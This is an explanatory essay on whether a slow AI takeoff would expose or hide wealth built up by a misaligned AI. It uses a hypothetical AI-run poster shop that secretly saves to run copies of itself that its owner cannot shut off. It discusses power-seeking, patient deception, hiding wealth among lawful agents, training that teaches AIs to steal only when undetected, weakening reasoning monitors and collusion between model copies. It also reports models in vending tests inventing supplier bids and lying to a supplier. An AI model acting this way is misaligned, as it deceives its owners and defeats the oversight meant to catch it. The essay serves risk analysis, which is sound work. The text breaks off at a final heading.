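# Would a slow AI takeoff expose or hide the wealth of a misaligned AI?

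## Takeoff speed, misaligned AI and money

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how long that period will last. Part of the argument is about whether a slow takeoff would make it easier or harder to find wealth that an AI had built up to serve goals nobody intended.

In a hypothetical example, two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell printed posters. In each shop, an AI chooses the stock, sets the prices, pays the suppliers and answers the customers, while a human owner reviews the accounts once a month. Each shop takes in $40,000 a month, spends $31,000, pays its owner $5,000 and puts the remaining $4,000 into a reserve, which holds $96,000 after two years. Both owners approved the reserve to cover a bad season. Alder's AI is saving for that purpose, but Birch's AI is saving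 to rent computers on which it can run copies of itself that its owner cannot switch off. The two shops' ledgers, bank statements and tax returns have the same entries, so an accountant could not find a difference between them until Birch's AI spends the money.

### AI agents and misaligned AI

The systems that run Alder and Birch are AI agents, meaning they act over many steps with little supervision, for example by buying, selling or paying. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates where developers are heading with an instruction from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to work out for itself the plan and the dealings with other people that the plan requires.

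Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tried modest versions of this with real money. It signed a three-year shop lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run the shop and manage its two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the company started a harder test, in which three leading models ran fifteen businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours, and that the model with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, had sold nothing. Alder and Birch are therefore better at business than the agents in that short trial, but agents already have bank accounts and payment cards like theirs.

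Alder's agent is a lawful agent, meaning that it does what its owner authorised, within the law. Birch's is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but picks the wrong shares is incompetent, whereas a misaligned AI may be very good at pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a poor presentation. By that standard, the fifteen losing businesses are no evidence of misalignment. Birch's agent would also not count as misaligned if its owner had secretly told it to save up for a crime, because it would then be doing what its user intended.

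Even the people who build an AI have trouble telling which kind of agent it is. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract. Just as no contract covers every contingency, no training signal captures everything the developer wants, so the system may learn to pursue something slightly or greatly different. Nobody can yet read its goals from the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up the model.

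### Why money would be useful to an AI

Birch's agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake to start saving it. Carlsmith argues that an AI that plans ahead and understands how the world works will tend to seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any goal. Money is one of the more flexible kinds of power. An AI can use it to buy computing power, which lets it run more copies of itself or run them faster. It can also pay people to do what software cannot, or buy influence, for instance by lobbying or by backing politicians or companies.

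Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because this helped them do better. The experiment is weak evidence about real economies, since the environment was very simple and the experimenters did not try to discourage the behaviour.

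Carlsmith also notes two limits to the argument. First, some misaligned systems would never seek resources. His example is an AI running a power grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it serves, which could do great harm without the AI trying to acquire anything. Second, AIs with perfectly good goals also have reasons to gather resources. If money helps with nearly every goal, Alder's agent will save as readily as Birch's, so the saving alone is very weak evidence that something is wrong.

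### Slow and fast takeoff

Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen ways researchers have measured takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined its speed by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent times, so even this slow takeoff would be a drastic change.

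Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thought a slow takeoff more likely because before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation group METR, warns that a "slow" takeoff would still be quick. On the slow view she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

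The two features of a takeoff that matter for a question about money are how long it lasts and how widely people use AI during it. Here, a slow (or gradual) takeoff lasts years, and people use AI across the economy during that time. Bostrom would call some of these takeoffs "moderate". A fast takeoff lasts days to months and happens mostly inside one or a few AI developers.

Duration and deployment usually go together, but they don't have to. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures them separately. It measures the takeoff in AI's abilities as the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from those tasks in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. It measures the takeoff in AI's effect on the world as the years between economic growth of 5 percent a year and 20 percent a year. Regulation or safety worries could keep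 very capable AI out of the economy for decades, in which case abilities would take off quickly and effects slowly. Davidson also cautions that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do.

The evidence from 2026 looks somewhat like that mixture. In November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Economists cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* argue that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last, which would make an imminent runaway less likely. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of the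 AI researcher Demis Hassabis, said in an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier was accelerating very fast but that companies would need a good while to reorganise around it. If businesses keep changing more slowly than the models, some AI systems could become very capable while AI agents still handle little of the world's money.

The opposite condition is an AI-saturated economy, in which AI agents carry out a large share of transactions and manage a large share of assets. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposed a similar way to measure the length of takeoff, as the time autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing, say, 10 percent of world economic activity to contributing 90 percent. He would exclude ordinary software, which makes no decisions of its own. Baumann treats AI's share of activity and its share of resources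 as nearly the same, but the distinction matters here because an agent could place a million orders a day for its owner and never hold a balance overnight.

### The two claims

The exposure claim is that a slow takeoff makes a misaligned AI's wealth easier to catch, because defenders have years to learn from early failures and build better checks. The camouflage claim is that it makes this wealth harder to catch, because lawful agents fill the economy with earnings and holdings that leave similar records. The AI's wealth could then go unnoticed even if the AI files honest accounts.

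The claim that a slow takeoff would expose a misaligned AI's wealth fits the general view that slow takeoffs are safer. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* reports this view about safety overall and leans towards it, but finds the case less than clear-cut. The claim that a slow takeoff would hide the wealth draws on a worry in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where AI systems that seek influence begin by being useful and looking harmless.

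Both claims can be true because they rest on different parts of the definition of a slow takeoff. Exposure comes mainly from duration and camouflage mainly from deployment. If regulators kept AI agents out of commerce for ten years while AI's abilities grew slowly, defenders would have plenty of time and no mass of similar accounts to search through. If agents had already spread through commerce when abilities leapt ahead within a few months, defenders would have many similar accounts to search and hardly any time. A slow takeoff in the full sense brings both the time and the accounts, so the outcome depends on whether defenders improve faster than the number of accounts grows. Deployment also helps defenders, because they learn partly by watching agents at work and would learn little about commercial fraud or theft from agents kept out of commerce.

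### Recording, attribution and purpose

People often treat three questions as one when they ask whether a misaligned AI's wealth would be visible: whether any record of the wealth exists, whether anyone connects it to an AI, and whether anyone sees that the AI's purpose is wrong.

In Birch's case, every dollar sits in a bank under the company's name, so missing records would not hinder an investigator. Money outside every ledger and register that an investigator could reach would be harder to trace. Carlsmith expects governments, financial institutions and computing centres to be monitoring for trouble, and he notes that some uses of wealth, such as manufacturing, need so much equipment that people would probably notice them.

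Attribution is less consistent. Birch's owner knows that an AI runs the shop, but the bank may see only a small company with a human director, and the suppliers may see only an email address. The News' *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco* reports that some of the people Luna interviewed for jobs did not realise they were talking to an AI. Hadfield and Koh point out that modern economies rely on legal identity for people and registration for companies, and that AI agents have no equivalent. They discuss requiring every agent that makes a contract to have a registered, legally accountable person or company behind it. Such a rule would tie Birch's reserve, and Alder's, to an AI and an owner.

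Birch's owner knows that the money exists and that an AI set it aside, but is mistaken about its purpose, taking the reserve for a prudent precaution. Knowing that an AI was behind the money wouldn't help an outside investigator much either in an economy full of AIs, because the same would be true of a great deal of other money. Conversely, a developer might discover in testing that one of its models seeks resources for itself, but not know whether copies of that model used by customers have set any aside.

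### What the dispute leaves open

Both claims assume that an AI system is misaligned and give no reason to expect this. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Christiano is now far more worried. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds if developers built the technology as quickly and easily as they could. He added that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any particular figure. Mother Jones notes that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

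The dispute also leaves open whether money is the best route to power. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide how far a power-seeking AI gets. They include financial resources, secrecy, hacking, control of automated factories and the ability to coordinate with copies of itself. The advantages Christiano stresses are hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. An AI that could break into a data centre would not need to save money to rent one, and its financial records would not reveal that it had this access. Saving suits a misaligned AI that is good enough at business to earn a surplus but still too weak, or too cautious, to take what it needs. A slow takeoff would prolong the stage at which AI systems are in that position.

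## Why a slow takeoff is said to help defenders

People can still stop an AI that has to save up for what it needs. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. Correction can range from easy, as when a developer sees that one of its systems has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, to very hard, as when an AI has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world. People who think a slow takeoff is safer expect many cases like the wallet before any like the hack.

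Their reasons come down to five premises:

1. A longer takeoff gives people more chances to notice an AI that is gathering money for itself.
2. Weaker systems misbehave first, and clumsily, so people learn from failures they can survive.
3. Defenders' own AI tools improve in step with the systems they watch.
4. Many firms and AIs of similar strength have reason to expose one that cheats.
5. A given sum buys less advantage when everybody else has strong AI too.

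Carlsmith's discussion of correction is the fullest and touches on all five, though he concludes only that correction may well succeed and that nobody should count on it. He also separates a takeoff's speed from its concentration, meaning how far one group pulls ahead of the rest. If a single company led throughout a ten-year takeoff, defenders would have plenty of time but no rivals to help them. The takeoff may also be fast. Christiano, the best-known advocate of the slow view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

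### More time to notice

With monthly reviews, Birch's owner has 24 chances to ask what the reserve is for in a two-year takeoff, but only three in a three-month takeoff. Carlsmith similarly argues that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious failures, researchers and governments have little time to use the evidence from those failures to change their research or decisions. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano expected a slow takeoff to make AI's importance obvious well before AI could do fatal damage, giving researchers time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to respond. But he added that all of this would happen within a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

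Extra months help only if each one brings a real chance of discovery. If the owner takes the reserve for a precaution in January, seeing a slightly larger figure in February adds very little to that chance. Gradual change may even make discovery less likely, because people get used to it. An owner who would have been alarmed to find $96,000 set aside in the first month may never be alarmed by a balance that grows by $4,000 at a time.

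Whole societies can be just as slow to respond. Carlsmith gives the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began paying attention in the late 1960s and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is much more optimistic about AI, but he raises a similar concern in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears that the risks of AI may be more like climate change in that they are diffuse, politically contested and gradual.

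*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no AI plots to seize power. Output would be growing fast in the meantime, and the apparent prosperity could hide the shift in who controls resources.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people can deal with a risk of this kind as it arises, because they will understand it much better once it has begun, they will have powerful AI to help them, and their incentive to act will grow as they lose more. That seems a fair answer for changes that show up in economic statistics, such as a falling share of income going to workers. But the same post contrasts these changes with a takeover by power-seeking AI, where it may be too late to respond once anybody sees the danger, and Birch's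 agent is power-seeking. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate than harm from the climate and easier to trace to its source, but money that an AI holds in reserve harms nobody until the AI spends it.

### Weak systems fail first

Weaker systems are easier to stop. Carlsmith also expects them to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. Suppose an early version of Birch's agent had simply sent one month's surplus to a computing company. The owner would have lost $4,000, seen the payment on the next statement and complained, and the developer would have looked for the same behaviour in its other customers' shops. That would be a warning shot, a visible failure short of catastrophe that leads people to act. Researchers may not have to wait for one, since they can try to provoke this behaviour in settings they control.

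A serious incident could prompt a response that extends well beyond the system at fault, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith cites the precedent of nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents, perhaps too much. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not continue with systems that keep failing.

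OpenAI has made much the same idea company policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes advanced AI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported a case of this. Limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed failures that the existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The conditions were favourable, because the model had few users and OpenAI could switch it off at any moment.

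To learn from small failures, a developer must also stop for them. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the earlier post tipped the company towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A payment of $4,000 to a computing company would hardly be such evidence. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, objected that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress and that its plan relied on unproven assumptions.

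#### Too weak or too clever

The stage of clumsy theft may be very short. To hoard money for its own ends, an agent has to understand that money will be useful later and that its owner would object. An agent that understands both is close to understanding that it should wait until the owner cannot interfere. Carlsmith suggests in a note that the period of open misbehaviour could be brief, or might never occur, if the awareness that makes an AI see the benefits of power is closely akin to the awareness that makes it avoid detection. This could happen even if AI's abilities grew gradually in every other respect.

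The best answer is that an AI can know about a risk and still misjudge it. People who steal from their employers know they might be caught, and employers catch many of them anyway. In a slow takeoff, businesses would also be running many AI systems of different strengths, in circumstances their developers never foresaw, and it would be surprising if every misaligned one judged its chances correctly. People would therefore probably see some warning shots. But the AIs they catch may not be typical, since those that judge their chances best are the least likely to be caught. People could catch a hundred AIs stealing and still not know how many others were waiting.

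#### Fixing the small failures

Training AIs against early failures can make later ones harder to detect. In a story from *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, companies ask AIs to find ways of making money, and some of the AIs break into other people's bank accounts. The companies train their systems against this, and the number of incidents falls steeply, but the training has taught the AIs to steal only when humans are unlikely ever to find out. One character points to the chart of falling incidents as proof of safety, and another replies that the AIs may just have become more patient. Carlsmith gives a simpler version, in which a developer penalises an AI for lying, which teaches it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

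The problem remains even if the repairs are sincere and mostly work. Suppose developers quietly prevent nearly every theft below $10,000, so the public never hears of one. Without medium-sized failures to frighten them into acting, banks and legislators would have no reason to tighten their own checks, and the first theft to get past the developers could be very large.

Barak proposes looking for scheming throughout training, so that developers find it when it first emerges, before the model gets good at hiding it. This would help with the patient AIs in Karnofsky's story if scheming starts out crude, though how much depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts. It would do little for banks and legislators, who can learn from failures only if developers tell them. A falling count of incidents is therefore stronger evidence of safety if the checks can catch even careful AIs. A developer can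 partly test this by planting thefts and counting how many its monitors find, but it can plant only the kinds of theft its staff can think of.

### Better tools for defenders

Carlsmith expects that by the time a misaligned AI tries to gather money, the world will have much better means of detecting and restraining bad behaviour, many of them using AI. Birch's owner, for example, might replace the monthly review with an AI bookkeeper that reads every order and payment as it happens. In a later essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the building of more capable AI, and in the other, it speeds up safety work. The hope is that the safety loop will either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects defenders to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to protect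 against rogue agents in real time. He calls the need for such defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

Yet Pachocki also reports that one of OpenAI's most important tools is getting weaker. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company has tried not to reward or penalise what they write there, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Monitors can then read the reasoning for evidence that could distinguish Birch's agent from Alder's, which a bank statement cannot provide. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the method, and expects AI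 progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. So defenders' tools may well keep pace in ability while defenders become less able to tell what an AI intends.

Defenders also have to trust the AI that does the monitoring. Barak argues that they can for now, because current models have what he calls bounded misalignment. They misread instructions, cut corners or pursue a task too eagerly, but they do not covertly work towards a separate goal. Two such models with different instructions have no common agenda, so one can monitor the other without colluding, even if the monitor is the stronger model. This argument applies less to Birch's agent, which is assumed to have a separate goal and whose AI bookkeeper might be another copy of the same model. Barak accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models.

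### Rivals who would expose a cheat

In a slow takeoff with many firms of similar strength, many people would profit from exposing a misaligned AI. Alder would gain customers if Birch closed, and the developer of Alder's model would gain from a scandal at the developer of Birch's. Barak, who wants companies to keep releasing advanced models widely, says that secret use inside a laboratory or an army leaves more room for silent failures than a setting with "millions of eyeballs and independent scrutiny". Rival AIs might help too. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI may have to contend with other misaligned AIs with different goals.

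He adds that they might cooperate instead. Copies of one model could share information far better than a human group can, and even AIs with different aims might find it worthwhile to work together against people. Human rivals are limited by how little they can see of a competitor's business. Alder's owner knows Birch's prices and perhaps its suppliers, but cannot see its accounts and would find nothing wrong in them anyway.

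The AI's own users are best placed to look, but competition also puts those who do at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that leave more decisions to AI. If checking each of the agent's decisions makes Alder slower to change its prices, Alder loses sales to Birch, and Alder's owner must check less or go out of business. Carlsmith sees the same pressure on AI developers. He can imagine people using certain systems even though all reasonably cautious developers know those systems are prone to seek power, because someone less cautious already uses them.

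*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such pressures are weaker than this suggests. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and trustworthy AI could help everybody reach agreements. The post adds that competition gives owners no reason to let AIs keep wealth for themselves, because an owner can compete by letting AIs make as much money as possible for him without oversight. This is convincing about who legally owns the money, but not about who controls it. In Birch, the owner has title to the whole $96,000 but doesn't know what it is for.

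### Money buys less when everyone has strong AI

An AI that would have overwhelmed everybody in 2018 might be unremarkable if its rivals are nearly as good, which is a large part of why Christiano thought takeoff speed mattered. Carlsmith likewise says that an AI's success depends on both its own abilities and the strength of the opposition. In a fast takeoff, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. An AI six months ahead of its rivals is about 1.4 times as capable as they are if abilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if abilities double every month.

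Money works in a similar way. Suppose that over two years the price of running an AI falls by three-quarters, while the total number of AIs running rises eightfold. Birch's $96,000 would then pay for four times as many copies as before, but those copies would make up half as large a share of the total. The smaller share matters when the AI has to outbid or outwit others. But if it needs a fixed amount of something, such as enough computing power to finish one piece of research, it is better off than before. The effect also weakens if the AI invests its money. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years, so idle cash halves relative to the economy, while money that grows by 19 percent a year keeps pace.

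The danger could also come from many AIs together. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a precarious position if most of the best systems sought power and drove most economic growth, even if no single one dominated. If a million shops used the same model as Birch and each held the same reserve, the total would be $96 billion.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reasons to expect people to stay richer than AIs. Developers can quickly supply more AI workers, which could push AI wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50 percent. A tax is useful because it takes the same share from Alder and Birch even if no one knows which is which. The post's broader claim, that income from capital will still go to human owners, is weaker here because it counts Birch's reserve as human wealth.

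### Which premises need visible misbehaviour

Three of the premises fail if nobody can see that anything is wrong. More time helps defenders only if there is something for them to notice, people learn from early failures only if they recognise them as failures, and rivals can expose a cheat only if they have found it. The premise about defenders' tools depends partly on visibility. AI can make computers harder to break into without anyone identifying a misaligned system, but an AI that searches accounts for a misaligned AI's wealth can find it only if something distinguishes it from other wealth. The premise that a given sum falls in value doesn't depend on visibility.

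Carlsmith allows that a misaligned AI with long-term aims may behave well for years after its release because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk. It may change course only when circumstances change, for instance after other AIs have thrown society into disorder. Birch's agent has paid every supplier on time and filed every return correctly. If it did so for two more years, its owner, its developer and its competitors would see more good accounts and no sign of any misalignment.

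## Why a slow takeoff might hide misaligned wealth

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes something close to a misaligned AI that keeps honest books for years. In Christiano's account, some AI systems try to expand their influence, and early on they mostly do so by being useful and looking harmless. They might, for example, sell services that make money for themselves and their owners. He doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful system takes its creators by surprise.

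### Gaining influence by being useful

In Christiano's argument, developers train an AI by searching through a huge number of ways a system could behave and keeping the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence, and understands the world well enough to plan, will also score well, because scoring well is how it gains influence. Its scores therefore look the same as those of a system that shares its developers' goals.

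Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, since many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a much narrower target. But developers gradually modify systems that already work, and they might get roughly the right behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default.

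Once such systems exist, rewarding the ones that seem good can backfire. If banks gave more credit to agents that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way for any agent to get credit. *What failure looks like* argues that people can suppress influence-seekers only if they have some advantage in knowledge over them. Birch's owner knows less than the agent, which handles every order while the owner reads the accounts once a month. Any AIs that people use to check the others may also be seeking influence. Christiano adds that a messy, distributed world gives influence-seekers more and more openings.

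Takeoff speed partly determines how messy and distributed that world is. Christiano's story assumes that people use AI fairly widely, which he says becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. In a very fast takeoff, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory. An AI there would have few lawful agents' accounts to blend in with, so a bank balance under its control would look very odd. Christiano still thinks these problems are worse when progress is fast, though a takeoff lasting several years would still scare him.

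### The camouflage argument

Christiano was writing about influence in general. Applied to wealth, his account becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a slow takeoff, many lawful agents earn money and manage assets.
2. A misaligned agent can behave as they do while it builds up wealth.
3. Observers see what an agent does, but not what it is doing it for.
4. The misaligned agent's wealth therefore draws no special attention.

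Lawful agents will be common in a slow takeoff almost by definition. Hadfield and Koh think agents that carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. The premise could still fail if owners let agents place orders but kept all the money in accounts the agents couldn't access.

Behaving like a lawful agent is more demanding for the AI. Birch's agent has to run a poster shop well for years without touching the reserve. Running the shop well, at least, seems within reach. Hadfield and Koh report that language models can behave like the agents in economics textbooks when they make choices, take risks and weigh the present against the future. They also warn that the way developers build these models can make their behavior depart from what economic theory predicts. Years of sensible trading would therefore be poor evidence of what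 an agent will do when its situation changes.

Money can serve many goals, so observers learn little about an AI's goals from seeing it acquire wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal identity and liability for AI agents, adds that an agent cannot run without computing power, so every agent needs some resources whatever its goal. A developer may learn more from a model's written reasoning, but banks and tax inspectors rarely have access to it.

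The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Birch would still receive ordinary attention. Tax inspectors audit some honest businesses, and Birch would be as likely to be audited as Alder. Whether an audit would find anything depends on why the wealth is hard to recognise. There may be too many accounts to search, the AI's misconduct may look like an innocent mistake, or the AI may have done nothing wrong yet.

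### Camouflage by number

Suppose Birch's agent had carelessly written in the order system that the reserve was for renting computers. Anyone who opened the file would know at once that something was wrong. But if agents ran two million shops and inspectors could read the files of 2,000 a year, they would have a one in a thousand chance of reaching Birch in any given year. If agents ran only twenty shops, as they might in a fast takeoff, one inspector could read every file in a week.

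This camouflage is fragile. If a supplier complains about Birch, the inspector can go straight to its file without searching those of the other two million shops. Software that could read every file would also lead inspectors to the note, unless it flagged more innocent shops than they could check. So large numbers alone protect only AIs that have left evidence nobody has read yet.

Finding one such AI might also expose others, though this depends on the unsettled question of what counts as one AI. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes linking each AI to an accountable human ("thin identity") from the harder task of telling AI agents apart. An inspector who finds the note at Birch knows whom to call, but not whether agents running on the same model at 40,000 other shops have the same plan. If they do, their similarity makes them easier to catch, because inspectors know where to look next.

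### Camouflage by resemblance

Now suppose Birch's ledger does differ from Alder's. The shops use different suppliers, and each buys 2,000 picture frames a month. Alder pays $6 a frame and Birch pays $6.90 for the same thing, which costs Birch an extra $1,800 a month. Birch's agent may be bad at bargaining, or it may be passing money to the supplier for reasons of its own. The second would be diversion, the use of an owner's resources for something the owner did not authorise.

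*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this distinction mathematically. In the model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a score the agent cares about and the owner does not. Diversion is the capacity spent on the unauthorised task, and it excludes failed attempts at useful work, such as fixing a bug. The firm's output is its productivity, multiplied by labour raised to one power and by useful AI work raised to another.

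Pinter assumes that the owner knows what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. An owner who sees only the output also cannot tell whether the agent is diverting capacity or is just less productive. If the exponent on useful AI work is one-half and labour stays the same, an agent that diverts 19 percent of its capacity reduces output by 10 percent. A 10 percent fall in productivity, perhaps because the agent is not very good at the job, would reduce output by the same amount.

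Real AI-run businesses have had plenty of innocent losses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop run by the AI agent Luna "looks like any other boutique" from inside. After five months, the shop had used up nearly 40 percent of its $100,000. It had taken in only about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and had let staff arrive late 27 times without a warning. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

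A second AI does not necessarily clear up the confusion. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of its model Claude. After staff talked Claude into selling goods at a loss, Anthropic put another AI in charge of it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An auditor who looked only at discounts would have seen a large improvement. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It also notes that the two AIs shared many blind spots because they were the same underlying model.

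People may not notice even large losses of this kind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of a market, two of which gave some employees a weaker model. Sales from a strong agent to a weak one averaged $24.18, against $18.63 between two strong agents. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when a strong agent sold it and $38 when a weak one sold it to the same buyer. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's deals. A shop owner has more reason to check prices than employees selling their belongings. Still, the weaker model paid $2.45 more for the same item, roughly an eighth of the average price, so Birch's 15 percent premium on frames is not much higher than what a weak but honest agent might pay.

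An investigator can look at the pattern of overpayments as well as any single price. Mona's tomatoes ended up on a shelf of odd purchases that the baristas called the "Hall of Shame", and only the shop that sold them gained much. A clumsy agent will probably overpay many suppliers by varying amounts, whereas an agent diverting money has a reason to favour whoever can help it. If Birch overpays only the frame supplier, month after month, the case for diversion is stronger.

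As a slow takeoff goes on, a misaligned AI may also find it harder to pass off its deals as ordinary bad bargains. Anthropic's AI-run shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks with newer models and better tools. Once most agents bargain well, a premium of 15 percent will stand out.

More capable agents may create a different kind of confusion by cheating on their owners' behalf. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a simulated year in which models ran competing vending machines and were told to make more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another model that falsely told a supplier it had a lower quote from a competitor. An investigator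 who caught either model would have found real misconduct, but the profits stayed in the business, and the people who set the task had given the model the goal of making them. If this sort of dishonesty is common in lawful-looking businesses, a false invoice is weaker evidence that an AI is taking money for itself.

### Camouflage by purpose

In the original example, Birch does not overpay anyone. The agent has so far used money only for purposes the owner authorised, so even an auditor with unlimited staff and perfect software would find no diversion as Pinter defines it.

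*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the difficulty of detecting a misaligned AI to that of foreseeing a military coup. Plotters will behave in whatever way hides their plans, so the warning signs are likely to be few and ambiguous. An officer who plans to seize power in ten years may earn every promotion on merit and have an entirely accurate service record.

Christiano expects some AIs to give themselves away early, for example when an automated company runs off with the money. More patient ones would keep behaving well until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. *What failure looks like* suggests this moment would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Birch's reserve would look innocent until then, and an investigation started then might well be too late.

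Patience has drawbacks for the AI, though. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI that has escaped human control must hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these tasks interfere with one another. A large training run, for instance, would make the AI easier to spot. Birch's agent avoids part of this conflict because it has not escaped and can save money openly. However, it cannot improve itself without spending money on something the owner would question, and renting computers would generate bills.

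The longer a misaligned agent waits, the more likely somebody is to replace it. Anthropic moved its shopkeeper from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5 within a year. If Birch's owner upgrades to a new model after twelve months, the reserve passes to an agent that may not have the goal of running secret copies. In that case, the old agent's saving will only have made the shop safer. The plan survives an upgrade only if the new model has the same goal, which could happen if the developer trained both models in a similar way. This is a serious obstacle in a slow takeoff, because there is time for many upgrades between when the agent starts saving and when the money would be useful.

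### AIs that pursue odd goals openly

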